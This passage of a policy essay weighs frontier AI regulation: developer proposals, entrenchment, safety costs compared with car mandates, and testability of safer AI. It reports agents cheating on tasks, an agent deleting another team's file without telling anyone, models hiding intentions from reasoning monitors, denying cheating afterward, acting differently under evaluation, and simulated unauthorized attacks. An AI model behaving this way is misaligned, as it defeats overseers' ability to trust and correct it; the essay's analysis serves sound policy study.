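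Anthropic asks for more, including a public report on risks at least every six months. It had less to change than its rivals, since it already favored close outside scrutiny. It also wants a channel for reporting "distillation", which means training a cheaper model on an expensive one's answers. Distillation is a security problem, but stopping it would also protect Anthropic's business. Fudan University reads an accompanying essay by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as partly meant to show investors the company's head start in compliance. Amodei says that Anthropic asked only for transparency while the risks were uncertain, and that the risks are now clear enough to justify binding rules like those for cars, aircraft and drugs.

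Anthropic's support for a power to block models could be self-interested, even though its own models would be among the first that an agency examined. A company may prefer a strict law to an unpredictable government. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, two days after Anthropic published its framework, the government used export controls to stop non-U.S. citizens from using two of the company's models. Anthropic's framework would let an agency act only on listed grounds and let developers challenge the agency in court.

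Google proposes an industry-funded regulator with company representatives on its board, overseen by a federal agency. Google argues that it could pay enough to attract experts and could keep up with the technology. Auditors would at first check only whether a developer had followed its own published procedures, and their reports would stay confidential. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, calls the audits "voluntary", although the paper compares the new body to regulators with binding rules. Google does a great deal of business in everyday products that use AI, and for these it wants to adapt existing law instead of creating a new regulator.

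Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, takes Google's point about expertise seriously but worries about a regulator that depends on companies for money, knowledge and board members. He would give public-interest members a majority on the board, set the funding by law, publish summaries of the audits and limit how staff move between the regulator and the companies. These changes would keep most of what Google says it wants from the plan, so Google's response to them would be a fair test of its motives.

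### Whether the rules would entrench the large labs

Some critics fear that these proposals would be too heavy a burden for newcomers. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's document, Khan (2026) compares the document's proposed audits and tests to a "tollbooth" that a start-up would reach just as it became able to compete with the leaders. OpenAI says it wants to reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law". Khan replies that this depends on who pays and where the threshold sits, and OpenAI specifies neither.

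Others fear that the rules would be too light on the labs. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that companies that might benefit from weak oversight should not write the rules. It says each of the three developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no proposal requires safety practices to be adequate to the risks. The second claim is a little unfair to Anthropic, whose framework would let an agency act when an evaluation finds a significant risk of catastrophe, though only as one of several options.

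CSIS found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while heavier bills failed. We would expect this pattern if the industry had captured the process, but also if legislators had sensibly started with what they knew companies could do. CSIS cautions that companies may prefer light rules because they want flexibility, not necessarily less safety.

A badly designed rule could justify both complaints. An annual paperwork audit, for example, costs a newcomer money and changes little at a large lab that already keeps the paperwork.

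Anthropic's thresholds are the most concrete answer to the charge of entrenchment. On a chip that does 400 trillion useful calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ calculations would cost about $14 million. Many start-ups could raise that much, so their protection would come from the revenue and spending thresholds. Google's initial threshold has no such protection, but reaching it would cost about $140 million at the same prices.

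Under the exemption, however, a company with $400 million in AI revenue and a $900 million research budget could release a model as dangerous as any of Anthropic's without facing the same duties. Legislators could avoid this by covering every dangerous model and paying for small developers' tests. Anthropic suggests government or pooled funding for evaluators, though mainly to keep them independent. Khan adds that because there are only about five frontier labs, the government might do the assessments faster and more independently itself.

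The three proposals could also be harder on developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, though none explicitly bans publishing a model. One of Anthropic's possible remedies is to make a developer restrict access to a model already in use, which is impossible once others have downloaded copies. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards, so a careful evaluator would judge it dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

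Defenders of open models argue that strict rules threaten the main alternative to buying from the large labs, as well as outsiders' ability to study how models work. Supporters of strict rules reply that nobody can recall a dangerous open model after its release, whereas a lab can withdraw a closed one. A rule that reflected this difference would benefit closed labs, but the difference is real. An even-handed law would also require closed labs to show what their models could do without safeguards, because someone who stole a closed model could remove its safeguards too.

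## How much does compelled safety cost?

A rule that costs little will do little harm to newcomers, no matter who profits from it. Most of the famous mandates were inexpensive; a catalytic converter, for example, added about 2% to the price of a car. Skeptics can fairly question whether such cases apply to AI, where a safer kind of system might need twice the computing power or arrive a year late.

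How much compelled safety costs depends on what we count. Leike's three alignment taxes were lost performance, development expense and delay. For manufactured goods, we also have to count the added cost of each unit sold. Some of these burdens were small in the precedents, but there is almost no evidence about others.

### What the equipment cost

Cost per unit is the best-documented measure. The table compares it with the average price Americans paid for a new car, which *Analysis of Light-Duty Vehicle Price Trends in the U.S.* (Abeles 2004) gives for each year from 1975 to 2001.

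| Requirement | Cost per car | Average price of a new car | Share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxidation converter, 1975 | $110 on the sticker | $4,950 | 2.2% |
| Three-way converter, General Motors, 1978 | $165–185 to the company, $100 to the buyer | $6,379 | 2.6–2.9%, or 1.6% to the buyer |
| Airbags, government forecast, 1984 | $320 | $11,375 | 2.8% |
| Airbags, carmakers' forecast, 1984 | $800 | $11,375 | 7.0% |
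| Stability control, 2007 | $58 on average | $21,605 (in 2001) | 0.3% |
| Replacing CFCs in a car's air conditioner, about 1990 | $6–8 for the coolant | $15,042 | 0.05% |

Some of these figures make the mandates look cheaper than they were. The converter costs come from Dexter, and General Motors put its first 2,200 three-way systems in small cars that sold for less than the average, so the converter's true share of the car's price was higher. The $58 for stability control is an average over all new vehicles, including the 71% that carmakers already planned to equip. If the whole cost fell on the other 29%, it would be $200 per vehicle, or almost 1% of the price. NHTSA (2007) still considered the rule highly cost-effective.

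The CFC row covers only the chemical, not the separate expense of redesigning car air conditioners. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) reports that use of the two most common CFCs was 40 to 60% below forecast once they cost $6 to $8 a kilogram, and a car's air conditioner held roughly a kilogram.

The final cost of airbags is hard to isolate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the value of the equipment that carmakers add each year. For the 1990 and 1991 models together, new safety equipment came to about $445 a car in 2001 dollars, or 2 to 3% of the price. Abeles attributes the large price increases of those years to airbags. The $445 is close to the government's forecast and well below the carmakers', although some of those cars had automatic belts instead of airbags.

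The largest one-year cost increase came in the 1981 model year, when three-way converters and the computers that controlled them spread across the industry. The bureau valued that year's new emissions equipment at $695 in 2001 dollars, or 4 or 5% of the price of a car, depending on how one adjusts for inflation. That figure includes some fuel-saving equipment. In *Effect of Emissions Regulation on Vehicle Attributes, Cost, and Price*, Chen, Abeles and Burke (2004) report estimates for the whole emission-control system on a 1981 car of about $875 to $1,350 in 2002 dollars, or between 5 and 10% of the price.

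The costs of small steps also add up. According to the trade publication Ward's, safety and emissions rules accounted for $586 (12%) of the average price of a car in 1975 and $4,018 (19%) in 2001. Department of Energy figures put the share at 18% in 1981. *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS* (Simons 2024) estimates that safety equipment alone, including what carmakers fitted before they had to, made up 9.2% of the cost of a 2019 car. Buyers' incomes kept pace with prices over the period Abeles studied. Americans have therefore accepted rules that cost up to a fifth of the price of a car, but over three decades and mostly a few percent at a time.

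### Development, performance and delay

Developing a device can cost a lot and still add little to the cost of each product. If General Motors spent $215 million on converters, as one observer estimated, it needed to recover only $21.50 on each of its first ten million cars. Smaller companies have fewer sales to spread such a cost over. Chrysler spent only 10 to 16% as much on emissions research as General Motors or Ford. American Motors mostly bought its technology from suppliers, and once the law required that technology, the company had to pay more or less whatever they charged.

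Mandates sometimes improved performance. Catalytic converters, for example, let engineers tune engines to use less fuel. According to two estimates that Chen and colleagues cite, the 1975 converter saved buyers between $65 and $310 once fuel and maintenance are counted. Safety equipment, however, added 239 pounds to the average 2019 car, about 7% of its weight, and heavier cars burn more fuel.

The comparison with AI is weakest on delay, which cost carmakers very little. Ford said it needed 44 to 60 months for a significant design change, but carmakers kept selling their existing models while they developed new ones. When a deadline slipped, the public waited longer for clean air, but the carmakers lost no sales. An AI law that requires months of testing before release would hold back a finished product while competitors sold theirs.

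Carmakers absorbed some of the cost of new rules instead of passing it all on to buyers. One study found that they absorbed the full cost of new emissions equipment at first and passed on two-thirds of it the following year. *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology* (Abeles, 2004) found that carmakers recovered most of the cost of airbags from buyers, but added more of it to the prices of popular or profitable models and dropped some standard features from others. The effect on sales was negligible.

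Costs also fell as factories gained experience. A federal study from the 1970s predicted the investment cost per car of emission controls, in 1970 dollars, with this formula:

C = 350 − 110 × (1 − e^(−0.33t))

Here t is the number of years after 1976. The predicted cost starts at $350, falls to about $261 after five years and levels off at $240, a reduction of almost a third. Actual costs also leveled off, slightly above the prediction. A mandate's first-year cost is therefore likely to overstate its long-run cost.

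### How far the forecasts missed

Carmakers predicted much higher costs than these, and people who favor strict AI rules often argue that industry always exaggerates. In one review of 12 environmental and workplace rules, industry's forecast was indeed too high every time, and more than double the actual cost in 11 cases. Companies sometimes deliberately inflated their airbag estimates by assuming they would make only a few. Government and safety campaigners often underestimated costs.

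Carmakers' forecasts of emissions costs were less one-sided. The EPA, assessing its own record, found that its forecasts had been within about 20% of the outcome, while carmakers' ranged from 50% too low to 140% too high. For the 1981 limits, the EPA predicted that each car would cost $388 more than a 1979 model (in 2002 dollars), while General Motors predicted $529 and Ford $596. The Bureau of Labor Statistics valued the emissions equipment added in those two years at about $880, more than any of them had predicted. Part of the difference is equipment for saving fuel, but this case offers little evidence that carmakers exaggerated the costs.

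Regulators' forecasts matter more, because legislators are more likely to rely on them. Harrington and colleagues compared forecasts with later studies for 25 rules, mostly American environmental and workplace rules, and counted a forecast as accurate if it was within 25% of the outcome. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 12 rules, accurate for five and too low for two. They could not determine the accuracy of the other six. The version published the next year, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), covers 28 rules. Forecasts were too high for 14 of them and too low for three.

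New technology explains part of this. When analysts first estimated the cost of giving up CFCs in 1986, nobody had a commercial process for making HFC-134a, which was soon used in the air conditioners of most new American cars. Similarly, a widely quoted early estimate of $860 a car for the original 1976 exhaust limits assumed a thermal reactor to burn off leftover fuel, exhaust recirculation, and two kinds of catalyst. The three-way converter made much of that hardware unnecessary.

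The other explanations for high cost estimates are less encouraging. Agencies sometimes soften a rule after estimating its cost and don't update the estimate. They may also choose the highest plausible figure because a court might strike down a rule whose cost they had understated. Companies object to an estimate that is too low but have no reason to correct one that is too high.

Total cost can also fall short of forecasts because companies do less than the rule intended. Steelmakers spent far less than expected on controlling emissions from coke ovens, largely because many of them did not fully comply. The EPA's forecasts of cost per unit of pollution removed were too high for three rules, too low for four and accurate for four. Some of the apparent savings therefore reflect safety that the public never received. Forecasts of benefits are often too high as well. The Cato Institute reports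 that in a later set of studies by the research group Resources for the Future, regulators had overestimated the benefits of 10 out of 22 rules by at least a quarter.

Some rules turned out to be expensive. The high-mounted third brake light, which Harrington and colleagues left out of their sample, cost about twice what NHTSA had forecast. A 1978 rule on workplace lead is closer to the AI case because the regulator was counting on new smelting technology, which did not become available. The only American smelter using one promising process went bankrupt. Companies relied on respirators and hygiene instead, and in 1994 exposure was still above the legal limit. If a law required a new kind of AI, developers could similarly end up adding more filters to the old kind.

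Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, doubts that regulators are biased at all. He cites a 2005 government review in which 16 forecasts were too high, 12 too low and 12 about right. He also points out that most forecasts can be too high even when they are right on average, if a few rules cost far more than expected. Averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost is misleading too. Suppose a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, and the regulator correctly forecasts the average, $100 million. The forecast will be either twice the actual cost or two-thirds of it. Those ratios average 1.33, so an unbiased forecaster seems to exaggerate by a third.

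Simpson therefore fitted a line to 18 pairs of forecasts and outcomes. If forecasts were right on average, the line would have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. He found an intercept of −0.092 and a slope of 0.948, both within the margin of error of those values. With only 18 rules, chosen because data existed for them, the test can't rule out a moderate bias. His more useful finding is that individual forecasts missed widely, from a fifth of the actual cost to 11 times too high. The claim that safer AI will surely cost less than companies say relies on a tendency with many exceptions.

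### What AI safeguards cost today

Developers have measured how much extra computing some of their own safeguards need and how many ordinary requests they refuse. Misuse classifiers are additional models that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic reported that theirs added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. A successor that Anthropic described in January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, cut the extra computing to about 1% and refusals to 0.05%.

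Most of the saving came from checking in stages. A test that needs little computing power screens every exchange, and only the suspicious ones go to the full classifier. If the first test adds 0.5% to the computing bill, and the full classifier would add 25% if it ran on every exchange but runs on only 2% of them, the total increase is 1%. This cost fell much faster than the cost of emission controls ever did. But refusals are not spread evenly, and a biologist whose honest work resembles weapons research will be refused far more often than the average of one in 2,000.

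Removing dangerous material from the training data also seems to add little to the cost of training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the request. Frontier models are far larger, so filtering might affect their performance differently.

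The full burden of monitoring is harder to express as a percentage. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can read it for signs of cheating. If the second model costs a tenth as much to run and reads everything, it adds about 10% to the running cost. But the written reasoning also has to keep reflecting what the model intends to do. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that when they penalized a model for thinking about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating. A developer that wants reasoning it can monitor may therefore have to give up training methods that would make the model look better behaved or perform better. The paper calls this loss the "monitorability tax".

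A later OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), reports that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model's reasoning is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power to reach the same result. The extra computing power depends on the task and the models, so a law could not rely on a single figure.

These percentages are shares of computing cost, whereas those for cars are shares of price. If computing makes up half the price, the first version of Anthropic's classifiers would have raised it by about 12% and the second by about 0.5%. Relative to price, the newer safeguards would thus be as cheap as stability control. A legislature could require them without imposing a greater relative cost than governments have imposed before.

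All these safeguards are additions to the kind of model that companies already build. The cost of filters doesn't help us estimate the cost of a different kind of system, such as one whose internal workings people can reliably inspect. Nobody can give a comparable figure for such a system, because nobody has built one that competes with frontier models.

### What six weeks are worth

A delay can be roughly converted into an amount of capability progress. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. At that rate, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points (14 × 6 ÷ 52).

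How much 1.6 points matters depends on how close the competition is. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, it scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five points is about four months of ordinary progress, so a six-week delay would use up about a third of that lead. But on November 17, about a week after the release, Epoch reported that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly drawn level. When the top models are tied, a company that alone delays its release by six weeks can expect to be in second place during the delay.

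The public gains much less time than Anthropic gives up. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which is plausible because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and its competitors did not stop. Anthropic therefore gives up 14 to 21 days of its own training schedule for each day of delay in dangerous capabilities. If a law imposed the same pause on every leading developer, none would fall behind the others, and the delay would probably be much closer to the full six weeks.

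Extra computing cost can also be expressed as a delay. Suppose the cost of reaching a given level of capability halves every year. A system that costs T% more then costs what its rival cost log₂(1 + T/100) years earlier. An 8% tax equals a delay of about six weeks, a 24% tax about 16 weeks, and a 100% tax a full year. The halving time is only an assumption, and the conversion doesn't work for a safer system that can't reach the same capability at any price. But it suggests that AI could absorb a larger tax than cars could. In a year, a safer model that costs double might be as cheap as today's unsafe one, while a car that costs double will still cost about twice as much as today's ordinary car.

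This helps only if every developer pays for safety, because customers choosing between two models compare current prices, even if the safer one costs less than anything on sale a year ago.

### Where the precedents run out

The most expensive single step for cars cost about 5% of the price, and three decades of rules together cost about 20%. An alignment tax below 5% is well within what governments have successfully imposed. For a tax between 5% and 20%, the car record supports gradually introducing several rules that each add a little. None of the precedents in the table supports a tax above 20%, and one that doubled the price would be far outside their range.

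A larger tax might still be worth paying. An NHTSA presentation put the yearly cost of car-safety technology at $26 billion and the value of the lives it saves at $260 billion, so the benefits would have exceeded the cost even if the equipment had cost several times as much. We don't know whether Congress would have kept the rules at that price. Drivers got rid of the ignition interlock, which came nowhere near doubling the price of a car, mainly because it annoyed them.

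Recorded costs are also low partly because of selection. Legislatures and agencies tend to drop or weaken proposals that look ruinously expensive, so no one can measure what they would have cost in full. This weakens the claim that compelled safety is usually cheap, though it doesn't show that an expensive mandate would fail.

Even a careful cost forecast for a new kind of AI system would give a lawmaker little guidance. If the errors were as large as the worst in Simpson's sample, a forecast tax of 20% could turn out to be 2%, which would hardly need a mandate, or nearly 100%, which would have no precedent. Engelhard and Volvo reduced that kind of uncertainty for exhaust by building the device and running it for 50,000 miles. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a government paying to build a safer design at a moderate scale and publishing what it cost to train and run, before deciding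 whether to require it.

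## Can a regulator define safer AI, test for it and learn what is feasible?

A government that knows what a safer AI design would cost can require it only if it can also define "safer" and test whether a model qualifies. Congress could limit cars to 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile because engineers could measure hydrocarbon emissions. AI testers now publish numbers that look similar. Some of these could support a legal limit, but those for the dangers that worry people most cannot yet.

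### What makes a limit enforceable

A performance standard needs a quantity that a regulator can measure and that rises and falls with the harm. Hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides form smog in sunlight, so a car that emits less of both does less damage. The test must also give nearly the same answer each time, or a company that fails will challenge the test, as carmakers successfully did over the airbag rule's crash dummy. And the result has to hold outside the test. A converter that worked only when new would not have cleaned the air much, so the Clean Air Act required cars to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles.

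Nobody has a quantity that measures the worst AI risks. Cotra (2026) acknowledges in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled method for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control. Cotra's job is to measure this risk at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on them. Bommasani and colleagues had already noted that there was no rigorous science of AI evaluation.

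Narrower measures exist, such as how often a model helps with a request for a weapon or how often an agent (a model that does tasks on its own) cheats. Critics doubt that even these measures predict how models behave outside the test.

### Whether AI tests can work like crash tests

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that passing a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, guarantees nothing about how a language model will answer the next question. Engineers expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 kilometers an hour to withstand one at any lower speed, because they know which variables matter, such as speed and the car's construction. But nobody knows which variables determine a language model's answer.

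To show this, they took 160 dangerous requests from an existing safety benchmark and wrote each in 20 ways, changing details like capital letters and punctuation but not the meaning. They gave every version to 11 models and had another model grade the 35,200 answers. The safety score varied with the wording by at least 5% for most of the models, and by as much as 20% for one. Some models refused a request in one wording and answered it in another.

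The car example is weaker than it sounds, because airbags that passed a 30-mile-an-hour crash test still killed children and short drivers in minor collisions. Regulators also approve drugs that nobody fully understands, because the patients in the trials resemble the patients who will later take the drugs. A regulator could similarly test a model on a large random sample of the requests it is likely to receive. If wording can change the score by 20%, the regulator can test many wordings and set the limit on the average or worst score. The experiment shows that testing with a single wording is careless, but it doesn't show that testing can't work.

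Sampling is much weaker when someone is trying to make the model fail. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, lists a 1.4% chance that a single attempt to get help with a chemical weapon from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra will succeed. If attempts were independent, somebody who made ten would have a 13% chance of success (1 − 0.986¹⁰), and somebody who made 50 would have about an even chance. Unlike drivers, who don't search for the angle at which a car will crumple, people who want a weapon will search for the wording that works.

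Sampling also can't rule out rare disasters. If a model fails in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs about 3/*p* runs without a failure. That is 300 runs for a limit of one in a hundred and three million for one in a million, and every run would have to resemble real use. So Stanovsky and colleagues are right that no benchmark can certify a model as safe. A limit on common failures that nobody is deliberately provoking is more promising.

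### A ceiling on how often agents cheat

Cheating is a good candidate for such a limit. Developers reward models in training for passing automatic checks, and models sometimes learn to pass the checks without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. Gray Swan measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

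| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

If a law set the ceiling at 5%, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the table would pass and the other four would fail. This would be a technology-following rule, because two companies have already met it, but it could still change a good deal, since the worst model cheats nearly 80 times as often as the best. A ceiling of 0.1% would be technology-forcing, because none of the 20 models tested has reached it.

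The measure has some connection to serious harm. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, was apparently an attempt to cheat on a test. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports on the same rankings, and its title summarizes the argument for caring about them. That argument is plausible, but nobody has shown that halving the cheating rate on small tasks would halve the number of break-ins.

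### What the ceiling would miss

An average can hide a concentrated problem. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4% and pass. The law would need a ceiling for each scenario as well as for the average. It would also need a minimum completion rate, because a model that gave up on every task would score 0% for cheating and pass.

The cheating rate depends heavily on what the tester tells the agent. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026), of the security company Dreadnode, gave 22 models the same 23 hacking exercises with three sets of instructions. Strict warnings against cheating cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although they made four of the models cheat more. On average, these models would fail a 10% ceiling with ordinary instructions and pass it with the strictest. A regulator would have to fix the instructions in advance, preferably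 to match what customers write.

An agent's teammates also affect whether it cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did if the cheat had been accepted. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A ceiling based on tests of single agents could therefore badly understate the problem in large teams, and companies increasingly use agents in such teams.

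Users also complain about many other things. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An automatic classifier labeled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.0% as reward hacking. These reports are unverified, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than a faked test result. Gray Swan's definition is also broader than the collection's reward hacking label and would include some of the destructive actions. Even so, a law that covered only faked results would miss most of the problems users report.

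A low rate of misbehavior on ordinary tasks also doesn't establish how a model behaves on dangerous ones. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that an earlier OpenAI model made unauthorized attacks more often than two of its predecessors. The testers had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, and all the targets were simulated. A regulator would want a separate limit for this kind of behavior.

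### Who counts the cheats

Testing models for cheating requires a definition of cheating and evidence beyond the models' own accounts. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or against its rules. Every model AISI tested on hacking exercises tried to cheat at least some of the time. When asked afterward, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI therefore uses another model to search the records for cheating and checks that model's results against examples found by hand. It treats the resulting figures as minimums because the search may miss some cheats.

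Measured rates of cheating can vary widely with the counting method. In Kouremetis's study, models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so about 37% of the passes were false. Two earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of records and 3.4% of successful runs. The audits covered different models and did not all count the same thing, so part of the gap may reflect real differences in how often the models cheated. A company facing a fine would dispute the part that depends on the counting method.

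*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) offers a partial solution. The benchmark builds opportunities to cheat into its tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. This makes the test about as repeatable as an exhaust meter, and no human or model has to judge the results. However, it reliably counts only cheating that uses the planted opportunities, and a capable model may find others.

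Developers would also train their models to the test. Some carmakers designed for IIHS's one-sided crash test, but they had to rebuild a car to do so, whereas an AI developer can train a model on thousands of copies of a test task. Gray Swan keeps its tasks private to prevent this, but a company that runs its own model could recover them from its records of what testers sent. If the ranking became a legal limit, companies would have far more reason to look for them. The regulator would need new tasks for every round of testing and, ideally, a way to run them where the developer can't read them.

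### Products that recognize the test

Volkswagen went beyond training to the test and installed software to cheat on it. In September 2015 the EPA announced that software in the company's diesel cars detected the official emissions test from clues such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About half a million cars in the United States had the software, and 11 million worldwide.

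The official test didn't catch this because it was always the same. Researchers at West Virginia University caught it by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable meters on board. The nonprofit that paid for the work had expected American diesels to do well. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and confessed only when regulators threatened not to approve its next models. Europe later added a road test for new cars. Because traffic and weather make road results less repeatable, the rules at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road.

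AI models can sometimes recognize that they are being evaluated, and this can change how they behave. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this among the reasons that testing a finished model is not enough. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, and some went to prison. A model may learn to tell tests from real work without anyone intending it, so the threat of punishment would be less effective at preventing it. A developer could honestly report a low cheating rate in tests that didn't hold when customers used the model.

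The remedy for cars should work for AI too. A regulator could compare the rate on official tasks with the rate in a random sample of real work, and investigate any developer whose models did much better on the test. Somebody would have to read customers' records, which raises privacy problems that testing cars on the road did not. Apollo Research also points out that the break-in at Hugging Face, the best-known AI incident of 2026, arose well before a finished model existed. A rule that checked only finished models would have missed it. Exhaust rules could wait for the finished car because a prototype in a laboratory pollutes very little.

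### How a regulator learns what is possible

Like the carmakers, AI companies know best what they can achieve, and they can gain by saying that a rule is impossible to meet. A public ranking helps a regulator challenge such claims by pointing to a company that has done better. AISI found no clear relationship between how capable models are and how often they cheat, and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. So a company whose models cheat in half their runs can't easily blame their capability. It might fairly reply that a fast, cheap model is harder to train well, and the regulator would then need to know about costs.

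Japan has used rankings this way for energy efficiency since the late 1990s. Under its Top Runner program, the government bases a target on the most efficient product on the market, and all manufacturers must meet it, usually several years later. A similar rule for cheating would bring the others toward OpenAI's 0.8%. But it wouldn't show whether 0.01% is possible, and the leader would have less reason to find out because its own progress would tighten the rule.

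For exhaust emissions, suppliers such as Engelhard filled this gap, because they had their own test results and would make money if the EPA believed them. The closest equivalent is the outside organizations that now study frontier models, but until recently they had little access. METR's reviewers had only Anthropic's internal risk report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it redacted nothing.

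Independent evaluators gained better access in the autumn of 2026, after a series of incidents in which agents went beyond their instructions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR and said the company wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of these agreements.

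| Assessor and company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, before October 2026 | The internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people with access similar to that of employees | No veto; Anthropic can redact narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say whether it agrees |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Public reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, and Apollo can explain the limits on its work |
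| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff on site for six weeks, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Public findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access too. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise, but welcomes it because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. The main weakness of all these agreements is that they are voluntary, so a company can decline to invite assessors back, much as Chrysler dropped Engelhard.

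Assessors can show that a model cheats, but to show that a solution exists, as Engelhard did, they would have to change how a frontier model is trained and measure the result. That takes a great deal of computing power and the developer's consent. Apollo's pilot comes closest, because one of its four questions is whether training itself rewards models for undermining their own alignment or human control. If some training methods do and others don't, a regulator would learn something about what developers can avoid.

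Assessors have less to gain from a strict rule than Engelhard did, though a mandate could bring customers to some of them, such as Apollo, which offers a monitoring product, and Goodfire, which sells tools for understanding models. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. This independence makes their judgments of risk more credible, but it also removes the profit motive that led Engelhard to spend its own money proving Ford wrong. A government that wants evidence of feasibility may have to pay for it or promise a market to whoever produces it.

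Cotra wants assessors to publish the evidence behind their conclusions, so that outsiders can judge both the company and the assessor. She adds that rival companies learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing it privately is legally and socially difficult. If METR described in detail how one company had reduced cheating, the others could copy the method, and a regulator could ask those that didn't why not. Narrow redactions would do little harm, but a right to remove anything "confidential" could easily cover the training details that matter most.

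### Rules that need no number

A government that can't yet set a safety limit can regulate how companies manage risk. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) calls this management-based regulation. The company assesses its own risks and writes a plan for controlling them, and the law penalizes it for failing to write a plan or follow it. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, largely works this way. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that companies design the safeguards and disclose the evidence for them because they have most of the expertise, and government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

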